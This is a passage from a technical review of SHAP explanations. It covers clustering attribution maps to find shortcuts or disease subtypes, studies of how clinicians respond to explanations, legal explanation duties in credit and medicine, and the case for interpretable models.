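|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nodule | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: nodule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C: chest drain | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B received the same prediction for the same reason, but their SHAP vectors are $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}=2.83$ apart, while each is only 2 from the vector of D, who has no nodule. A and C have identical vectors, although the network responded to a nodule in one and a drain in the other. Clustering these vectors would group A with C but not with B.

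If the highlighted areas in two maps don't overlap, the distance between their vectors is the same whether the nodules are side by side or at opposite ends of the lungs. Blurring or shrinking the maps before clustering makes nearby areas overlap, but not areas in different lungs.

### Handwritten digits

Lin and Fukuyama ran into this problem in their 2026 comparison of classifiers. They trained three classifiers on 20,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, each 28 by 28 pixels, and tested them on another 5,000. One of the three was a convolutional neural network, which can detect a small pattern, such as an edge or a curve, anywhere in the image.

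| Classifier | Accuracy | Groups in a UMAP plot of the SHAP vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 80% | many small clusters that match the tree's leaves |
| XGBoost | 96% | clusters that match the digits |
| Convolutional network | 98% | clusters for 5, 7, 8 and 9, with the other six digits merged |

The most accurate classifier therefore had less distinct clusters than XGBoost. Lin and Fukuyama attribute this to the same stroke falling on different pixels in different images of a digit. The network still recognises the stroke, but SHAP credits different pixels each time. XGBoost relies on fixed pixels, which would make its SHAP vectors easier to compare.

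The network's SHAP values still contained the information needed to separate the digits, but comparing them pixel by pixel hid it. Summing the values over all pixels for each of the ten digits would recover the network's ten scores, apart from their known averages, and those scores identify the digit correctly 98% of the time.

Misalignment is a plausible explanation, but Lin and Fukuyama did not test it. One test would be to shift an image a few pixels and measure how far its SHAP vector moves. Sampling error could also have blurred the network's clusters. Lin and Fukuyama describe Kernel SHAP as the most popular choice for neural networks, and it can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of 784 pixels. TreeSHAP avoids this error for XGBoost. Medical images are likely to be harder than digits, since a digit fills much of its image while a nodule may be small and almost anywhere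 in the lungs.

### Chest X-rays grouped by their SHAP maps

Ravi, Khoshrou and Pechenizkiy (2020), in *ViDi*, clustered SHAP maps of chest X-rays to help radiologists review whole groups of similar images at once during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used 5,863 X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, and 392 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with severity scores from 0 to 6. They trained a network on three tasks, computed Deep SHAP maps, and grouped the maps with k-means.

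| Task | Accuracy | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia or normal | 94% | 25 |
| COVID-19 or normal | 98% | 20 |
| Mild, medium or severe COVID-19 | 91% | 22 |

Ravi and colleagues judged the clusters by looking at examples and by measuring homogeneity, which is 1 if no cluster mixes different classes. On the COVID-19 data it reached 0.80. A score this high is unsurprising, because the classes were the ones the network had learned to predict. If two classes are equally common and a network classifies 98% of each correctly, grouping the images by predicted class gives a homogeneity of about 0.86. Homogeneity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, and the team chose large numbers to raise it.

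They say the clusters group images with a similar extent of infection, but they did not measure this. They also did not test whether radiologists who saw the clusters worked faster or made better decisions. Nor did they check whether images clustered by hospital or scanner, which networks trained on COVID-19 X-rays often learn to use as shortcuts.

Misalignment could affect these clusters too. During training, Ravi and colleagues randomly flipped half of the COVID-19 images left to right, which teaches a network to treat the two lungs alike. The SHAP maps still show which lung was affected, so two patients with the same disease in opposite lungs can end up in different clusters. That may help a radiologist sort patients by where the infection is, but it is a drawback for anyone looking for types of disease.

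### Explanation-weighted clustering

Thunold, Riegler and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Diagnostic Framework Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Clustering*, found a way to compare what the highlighted areas look like instead of where they are. They worked with images from inside the digestive tract. Their method, explanation-weighted clustering, has five steps:

1. Train a network to tell healthy images from abnormal ones.
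2. Slide a grey square over each image that the network classifies as abnormal, and record how much the prediction changes. The importance of a pixel is the average change over all the squares that cover it.
3. Set negative importances to zero, then multiply each pixel's colour by its importance. The important parts of the image keep their colours and the rest turns dark.
4. Run the weighted image through a network and take the values from the layer just before the final decision. This layer averages over positions, so its values depend mainly on what the highlighted area looks like.
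5. Reduce these values to fewer dimensions and group them with k-means, using the number of clusters that has the highest silhouette index.

The second step measures importance by covering parts of the image, but a SHAP map could be used instead. Multiplying the map by the image in the third step restores the colour and texture that the map alone lacks.

Thunold and colleagues tested the method on two datasets in which they knew the reason for each abnormal label. In the first, the healthy class was 10,000 real images, and the abnormal class was the same images with either a yellow rectangle or a blue ellipse added. The second had 2,056 healthy images and 2,056 abnormal ones, half of which showed real polyps and half an added blue ellipse. They labeled the training images only "healthy" or "abnormal", and the network classified every test image correctly.

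They scored the clusters with the Rand index, the share of image pairs that two groupings both put together or both keep apart. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0.5 for random ones when there are two equal groups. On the first dataset it was at or near 1. On the second it was 0.92 when a network trained on everyday photographs supplied the values in the fourth step, and 1 when the network trained on the medical images did. With two equal groups, 0.92 means that about 4% of the images were in the wrong group.

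Planted shapes make this an easy test. Each shape spanned 20% to 25% of the image's width and height and had a single bright colour. Once the weighting had darkened the rest of the image, average colour alone might have separated yellow shapes from blue ones, or blue shapes from pink polyps. Every abnormal image also had only one intended reason for its label, whereas a patient can have several signs of disease at once.

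Real subtypes of a disease may differ only slightly in texture or shape. A harder test would be to train a network to detect polyps and check whether the clusters match the polyp types that pathologists distinguish under a microscope. Thunold and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic shapes limit their results, and that any medical finding from the method would need to be confirmed in clinical trials.

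### Spectral relevance analysis

Spectral relevance analysis, the best-known method for clustering attribution maps, was designed to find faults in classifiers, not subtypes of disease. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions.

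The method uses maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. The values in each map add up to the network's output, whereas SHAP values add up to the difference between the output and an average. The analyst computes a map for every image of one class, shrinks the maps to a common size, and groups them by spectral clustering.

Spectral clustering starts from a table $S$ of the similarities between maps, often keeping only each map's nearest neighbours. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$, the algorithm computes the eigenvalues of

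$$L=I-D^{-1}S.$$

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Suppose four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If all four maps are equally similar to one another, the eigenvalues are 0, 4/3, 4/3 and 4/3, so there is one group. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so the analyst looks for a large gap between successive eigenvalues. Unlike the silhouette index, the gap can indicate a single group. Choosing the number of clusters still involves judgement, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extended the method to larger datasets, calls it a critical decision.

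Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of everyday photographs and found four kinds of map for the class "horse". One kind highlighted the horse and its rider, another highlighted hurdles and other signs of horse riding, and the other two highlighted a source tag, a line of text on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Removing the tag made the classifier much less confident that the image showed a horse, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

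The tag formed two clusters because its position differed between upright and wide photographs. This is another case of misalignment, since a single shortcut looked like two. It did little harm here because both clusters visibly showed a tag, but a researcher who found two such clusters among patients might have reported two subtypes.

The method also revealed a fault that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by hand. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software added around photographs to make them square. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the fault.

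### Looking for shortcuts in medical images

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, included spectral relevance analysis in a study of ADNI brain scans, 990 from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it. They suspected that networks were using the outline created by skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes everything outside the brain.

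They trained networks on the original scans and on versions reduced to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter. With skull-stripping, accuracy was 82% on the original scans and 78% to 82% on the black-and-white ones, so the networks hardly needed that contrast. This does not prove that they used a shortcut, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, which makes brain shape a real sign of the disease. More worryingly, on the researchers' own Austrian scans, the accuracy of two of the three networks trained on skull-stripped black-and-white scans fell from 78% to 58% and from 80% to 52%, close to guessing. Skull-stripping had also produced systematically different brain volumes in the Austrian and ADNI scans.

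Clustering one network's maps revealed a group that highlighted parts of the skull, which the researchers had not expected. This is a useful warning, but the main evidence about what the networks used came from changing the scans and retraining the networks.

Delzer and Bender (2026) test the method more directly in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained nine networks on images with known shortcuts and tried to use spectral relevance analysis to label which images contained the shortcut. In four of the nine cases they could not get usable labels, even after trying different network layers and clustering algorithms and inspecting the plots by hand. Some of the successes took so much tuning that Delzer and Bender doubt that someone unaware of the shortcut could repeat them.

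One of the clustering failures involved a network trained on images of breast-cancer tissue from two hospitals, one of which produced pinker slides than the other. In the training data, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other. The network was 99% accurate on new images with the same imbalance, but only 55% accurate when the hospitals and diagnoses were evenly mixed.

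A likely reason is that only 8 of the 400 training images in each class lacked the usual colour. When nearly every image in a class has the shortcut, there are few exceptions to compare with the rest. Delzer and Bender got usable labels for a version in which one class was evenly split between the hospitals, and for ovarian follicles, where the shortcut was size and about a fifth of each class were exceptions. Labelling every image is a stricter test than noticing that a shortcut exists. An engineer may need only one suspicious cluster to start investigating, but finding none is poor evidence that a network has no shortcut.

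### Ways round misalignment

Registration software warps every brain scan to fit a common template, so that a given position means roughly the same part of the brain in every patient. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the clusters. They used 452 scans that reflect iron levels in the brain, half of them from people with probable Alzheimer's disease. They trained three kinds of network on the unwarped scans, then clustered the attribution maps before and after warping the maps to the template.

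Before warping, the maps of the network trained on skull-stripped scans formed groups that differed partly in the outline and volume of the brain. After warping, these groups merged. Of the three networks, only the one rewarded during training for using the brain and ignoring the background had clusters that matched the diagnosis, and only after warping. One of its clusters contained only patients with Alzheimer's disease, a second mostly healthy people, and a third was mixed.

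Tinauer and colleagues warn that warping can hide features that depend on position. An engineer looking for faults might want to see those features, such as a network's use of the brain's outline. Registration also works only where patients have the same anatomy. It can line up the hippocampus in two brains, but not a polyp that only one patient has. Even in the brain, registration does not fully correct for shrinkage, so some clusters may reflect warping errors.

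Researchers can avoid the problem by replacing the pixels with measurements such as the volume of each brain region, but the classifier can then use only what was measured. Even then, the clusters may not be useful. Schulz and colleagues used such measurements from UK Biobank scans and recovered the hidden age groups only weakly.

**Clustering learned concepts.** The deeper layers of a network contain channels that respond to larger patterns. Suppose one channel responds to nodules and another to chest drains. Adding up the credit in each channel over all positions gives patients A and B the vector $(2,0)$ and patient C $(0,2)$. The two patients with nodules are now grouped together, apart from the patient with the drain.

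Delzer and Bender recommend deeper layers for similar reasons, especially where two features overlap in the image, as colour and texture do. But real channels may respond to mixtures of patterns that have no medical name, and summing over positions discards location even when it matters for the diagnosis. The analyst must also choose the layer and the number of clusters. *ConsensusXAI* clusters the concepts that networks learn from retinal images and combines them into one map. For images the networks classified correctly, six clusters gave the clearest maps with one network and eight with another. For misclassified images, two clusters worked best. Choosing the number that gives the clearest map is risky, because a clear map can still misrepresent the network.

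### Finding faults or finding subtypes

There is much better evidence for using these methods to find faults than to find disease subtypes. Lapuschkin and colleagues found two faults in image classifiers and confirmed both by editing images. Shortcuts such as tags or borders also tend to stay in the same few places, so misalignment is less of a problem. A single confirmed case shows that a network needs fixing, even if the clusters are otherwise untidy.

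Claiming that a cluster is a disease subtype requires more evidence, because editing an image can show what the network uses but not whether two groups of patients have different diseases. Ravi and colleagues compared their clusters with labels the network had learned, and Thunold and colleagues separated polyps from painted ellipses. In the study of iron in the brain, the clearest clusters matched the diagnosis, which the network had learned to predict. None of these three studies checked whether patients in different clusters had different outcomes or responded differently to treatment.

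Looking for faults and looking for subtypes can call for opposite choices in preparing the SHAP maps. To look for faults, an engineer should first cluster the maps in their original positions, including the borders and the area outside the body, where tags and padding appear. A researcher looking for subtypes would do better to remove differences in position that have no medical meaning, then check that the remaining clusters do not simply match the hospital, the scanner or the software that prepared the images.

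## How clinicians and other decision-makers use SHAP explanations

A doctor who sees a SHAP plot next to a prediction may follow the model's advice more closely, report more trust in the model, or make a better decision. Following the advice more closely and reporting more trust don't necessarily lead to better decisions, because the advice is sometimes wrong.

Researchers often measure acceptance by how far people move towards the advice:

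$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's advice}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

If a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, sees a recommendation of 4 and then orders 3, the weight of advice is 0.5, regardless of whether the patient needs 2 units or 4.

### Acceptance and stated trust

Hur and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect doctors' use of a model's advice in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 63 surgeons and physicians six written cases about ordering blood before an operation. The doctors made a decision, saw the model's recommendation and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and an explanation in clinical language. The average weight of advice, which measures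 how far the doctors moved toward the recommendation, was 0.50, 0.61 and 0.73 respectively. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability rose in the same order. The SHAP plot therefore made doctors more willing to follow the model, and adding the clinical explanation had a further effect of about the same size. Weight of advice does not show whether the final orders were better for patients.

Many studies only ask users for their opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats, and 9 said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. The paper calls this strong validation of its approach but also says the survey is not clinical validation. The second description is right, because nobody tested whether the cardiologists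 trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones.

Doctors do not always like SHAP, especially on images. Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, showed 54 medical professionals ten images from the digestive tract, each with a Grad-CAM map, a SHAP map and a network's prediction of whether it contained a polyp. Asked which map would be useful in clinical practice, 30 chose Grad-CAM, 3 chose SHAP, 14 wanted both, and the others said that either would do, or neither. Respondents also tended to rate Grad-CAM higher for trust, highlighting the correct area and its colours. But they agreed poorly on which map was more helpful for a given image (a kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

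These answers concern how the maps looked to the doctors. The SHAP software divided each image into segments and coloured them pink or blue, while Grad-CAM produced a smooth patch of colour. A doctor could reasonably find the smooth patch easier to read, but that isn't evidence that it showed which parts of the image the network had used. Hicks and colleagues did not measure whether either map helped anyone find polyps.

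SHAP is more popular for tables of patient data. Most cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* thought it was excellent for a quick overview and often sufficient. Eight wanted it combined with other explanations. For uncertain cases, they valued counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the patient's data that would change the prediction. Using counterfactuals for these cases is sensible because SHAP values do not reliably show how changing the data would affect the prediction.

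What people say about an explanation can also differ from how they use it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulated treatment decisions. The physicians' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

Technical training does not prevent over-trust either. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and a type of additive model to examine data in which the researchers had planted faults, and then surveyed 197 others. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many took the plots at face value, and some who noticed something odd invented an explanation for it. A popular, publicly available tool with attractive graphics seemed trustworthy to them before they had checked anything.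 This matters because hospitals and banks rely on data scientists to catch faulty models before anyone else uses them.

### Whether decisions improve

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare decisions made with the prediction and explanation to decisions made with the prediction alone. Otherwise, any improvement may come from the prediction. In three small studies, the same people made decisions without a model, with its prediction, and with its prediction and an explanation.

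| People and task | Explanation | No model | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 clinicians, insulin doses | Shapley-based | error of 1.14 units | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 10 clinicians, age of a fetus | similar training images | error of 23.5 days | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | SmoothGrad map | 82.5% correct | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Results improved slightly in each study when participants saw the explanation, but never by a statistically significant amount. With so few participants, the studies could easily have missed a modest benefit. Practice may also account for some of the gain, because the explanation always came last.

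The insulin study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), is the closest to SHAP. It used a Shapley index that credits pairs of features as well as single ones. Clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, and a panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses. Average confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 without the model to 7.8 with the prediction and 8.5 with the explanation. Both junior and senior clinicians were more confident with the explanation than when working alone, but only the junior clinicians were significantly more accurate.

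He and colleagues had also adjusted the explanations to fit medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and their blood sugar after lunch had risen. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense, so the researchers added a constraint that reversed the sign. With all the constraints in place, specialists judged 74% of the items in the explanations fully correct, up from 53%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the network. If the network really had lowered the dose for a bad reason, the correction would have hidden a fault that was visible in the original explanation.

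In the fetal-age study, the average results hid large differences in how individual participants responded to explanations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images. With explanations, one participant went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, and another went from 97% to 69%. Confidence rose slightly, while stated trust and weight of advice did not change significantly. Unlike in some earlier research, the participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including experience, predicted who would benefit. The model's average error was 9.4 days, and the participants would have done better by copying its estimates.

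The brain-scan result comes from the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (about 16%) at low risk of bias.

A larger SHAP study had a positive result, but at no stage did it show doctors the predictions without the SHAP plots. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, recruited ten lung-cancer specialists and ten less specialised doctors. Each assessed ten patients who had received immunotherapy, first from the clinical data and any available scans, then with a model's predictions and SHAP plots as well. They predicted whether the treatment would control the cancer, meaning shrink it or stop its growth. Sensitivity, the share of controlled cancers they identified, rose from 72% to 87%, and accuracy rose from 57% to 65%.

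However, treatment had controlled the cancer in 65 of the 100 patients, so predicting success for everyone would also have been 65% accurate. Judging from the reported figures, the doctors recognised about 29% of the treatment failures without the tool and 24% with it. The tool mainly made them more optimistic. More optimism would help if the main danger is withholding a treatment that works, but it would not help doctors identify the patients who need something else. The doctors also sorted patients into five ranges of survival time, and their accuracy rose from 16.5% to 22.5% with the tool. Choosing a range at random would be right 20% of the time.

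Agreement between specialists and non-specialists on disease control rose much more, from a kappa of 0.11 to 0.48. Two doctors who follow the same model will agree whether or not it is right, so this increase does not show that their assessments became more accurate.

The clearest benefits so far are for people with less experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and others in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but gave experts no significant benefit. However, less experienced users may also be less able to recognise bad advice.

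### When the model is wrong

One argument for showing doctors explanations is that they can then catch a model that reached its answer for a bad reason. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested this in a randomised study. It asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from nine written cases with chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For six of the cases, the clinicians also saw a model's predictions. Half of these came from a standard model and half from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, overdiagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with heat maps as explanations, and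 231 to see them without.

| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73%. Heat maps reduced the damage from the biased model by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The maps visibly highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but most clinicians did not use this to reject the prediction. The maps were not SHAP maps, so the result does not measure the effect of SHAP. It does test whether clinicians recognise bad reasons for a prediction, which people hope they will do with SHAP too.

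The smaller studies had similar results. When they could see the SHAP plots, the lung-cancer specialists in Prelaj and colleagues' study followed 72% of the model's wrong suggestions, and the non-specialists followed 64%. The doctors as a whole followed 74.5% of its correct suggestions, so the specialists could hardly tell good advice from bad. In the eye-tracking study, physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look noticeably more at the explanations that might have shown what was wrong.

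An explanation can also be wrong while the prediction is right. In ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the features and their contributions, without telling the clinicians, so that the explanations made no medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, and junior clinicians were particularly vulnerable. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it does not show how much the doses got worse.

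Fluent text may be even more persuasive. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study in which people diagnosed skin conditions from images with a model's help. When the model was wrong, lay participants' accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if a language model also explained the answer. Primary-care physicians were less swayed by the explanations. The text did not make them significantly more accurate, but their confidence more closely matched whether they were right. This is useful because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order another test. The study is relevant to SHAP because developers have begun to turn SHAP values into written reports, as in the cardiology survey.

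### What a lender or hospital must tell the person affected

Patients and people refused a loan need different things from an explanation than doctors do, and they usually cannot examine the model. Several laws require some form of explanation, but they differ in who must receive it and when the requirement takes effect.

| Rule | Who must explain, and to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | lenders, to applicants they refuse | the 1970s |
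| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | organisations that make fully automated decisions, to the people affected who ask | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | developers of high-risk systems, to the organisations that use them | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those in products such as medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | organisations that use certain high-risk systems, to the people affected | unclear before 2 December 2027 |

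In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants they can ask for them. Under the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the scoring system actually used. This counts against conditional SHAP for this purpose, because it can assign importance to a feature the model ignores.

The commentary leaves the choice of method open but gives two examples. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. For a scorecard that adds up points, these are the factors with the lowest interventional SHAP values when the comparison group is used as the background.

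| Factor | Applicant | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Credit history | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 10 | 12 | 18 |

Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls short by 10 points on income, 7 on credit history and 2 on the third factor, so the main reason is income. Compared with those who just passed, the shortfalls are 4, 10 and 8 points, so the main reason is credit history. Both notices would follow a method that the commentary accepts, but the second is more useful to someone who wants to know what separated them from approval.

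The commentary's examples are based on a scorecard, and complying with the rule is harder with a black-box model. In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders cannot use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving accurate, specific reasons. In a footnote, the Bureau warned that explanations produced after the fact are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A new administration can change such guidance, but the law itself requires lenders to give reasons.

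In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check rated her credit too poor. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

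The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their personal data would have changed the result. A lender could find this out by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the model, but a list of SHAP values does not provide this information.

Advice on how to change a model's decision may no longer hold by the time a person has followed it. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and told to raise her account balance from 4,000 to 14,000 dollars. She saves for two years, but when she applies again she is 34, and a complex model may treat her differently. They propose giving borrowers an explanation card that states when the advice holds. Their example card, based on a decision tree trained on old German loan data, advises an applicant to save 100 marks but states that this works only if the applicant does not open a current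 account. It also warns that changing jobs could alter the result.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only listed uses, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. SHAP values might help explain the main elements, but they don't show what part the system played, for instance whether a loan officer could overrule it.

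Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter but applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so it is uncertain what a refused borrower can claim under it before December 2027. In the meantime, the borrower can rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

Hospitals have fewer duties of this kind. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that the right in Article 86 does not cover medical devices, and that the GDPR gives no general right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision. If a doctor weighs a model's prediction before deciding, the decision is usually not fully automated. A patient may therefore have no right under these EU rules to see the SHAP values behind a diagnosis, but Article 13 will require developers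 to give the hospital enough information to interpret the output.

None of these laws, nor the court's ruling, mentions SHAP. American, Canadian and British medical regulators have jointly published non-binding principles on transparency, which do not require a particular explanation method. One regulator, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, does name SHAP. Its 2020 guidance, written with the Alan Turing Institute, lists SHAP among several optional techniques and warns about how much computation it requires. So a lender or developer cannot show that it has complied with the law merely by using SHAP. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards for the AI Act, and developers who follow them will be presumed to comply.

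### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black-box models, even when they come with explanations. She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would be as complicated as the black box, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases, and the user cannot tell which. She recommends using a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a score that adds up a few points.

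This argument applies more to methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler copy, than to SHAP. SHAP values can be exactly right by their own definition, but they summarise the model so heavily that very different models can have the same values, so the reader still has much the same problem.

Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful features, readable models are often almost as accurate as black boxes, contrary to the usual objection. For example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial score used in American courts. Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, as in the gene studies, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

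The lung-cancer study gives this mixed support. The doctors' tool was based on logistic regression and a similar model for survival times, both of which can be written as weighted sums. On new patients from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, conventional models using routine clinical and blood data predicted two-year survival about as well as deep networks did, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73. On patients from a Chicago hospital that had supplied no training data, the AUROCs were 0.60 for the conventional models and 0.63 for the networks, and for six-month survival they were 0.64 and 0.72. A hospital should therefore compare both kinds of model on its own patients before assuming that the simpler one is as accurate or much less accurate.

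Some studies blur the distinction between interpretable models and models explained after the fact. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* cites Rudin's argument and concludes that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, but it relies on SHAP to explain its predictions. This conclusion supports Rudin's argument only if people can understand the model without SHAP.

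Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and no short list of rules about pixels can find a tumour. Rudin's solution is a network that compares parts of an image with examples from its training data and bases its prediction on the similarities. According to the 2026 radiology review, there is a strong argument for preferring interpretable models where they perform about as well as black boxes, but black boxes still dominate clinical use.

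In Nicolson and colleagues' fetal-age study, the explanations were part of how the model made its predictions, as Rudin recommends, but they still did not significantly improve the clinicians' estimates. Some participants thought the model used the wrong features, because they used different ones to estimate age. Similarly, the lung-cancer specialists followed most of the wrong advice from a model that was a simple weighted sum.

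Simple models can also be misread. Anyone can follow the subtraction in the earlier example of sex and the blood marker, but a reader might still conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. However, people can check a readable model. An engineer can inspect every rule before a hospital uses the model, and a lender can work out exactly which changes would have led to approval.
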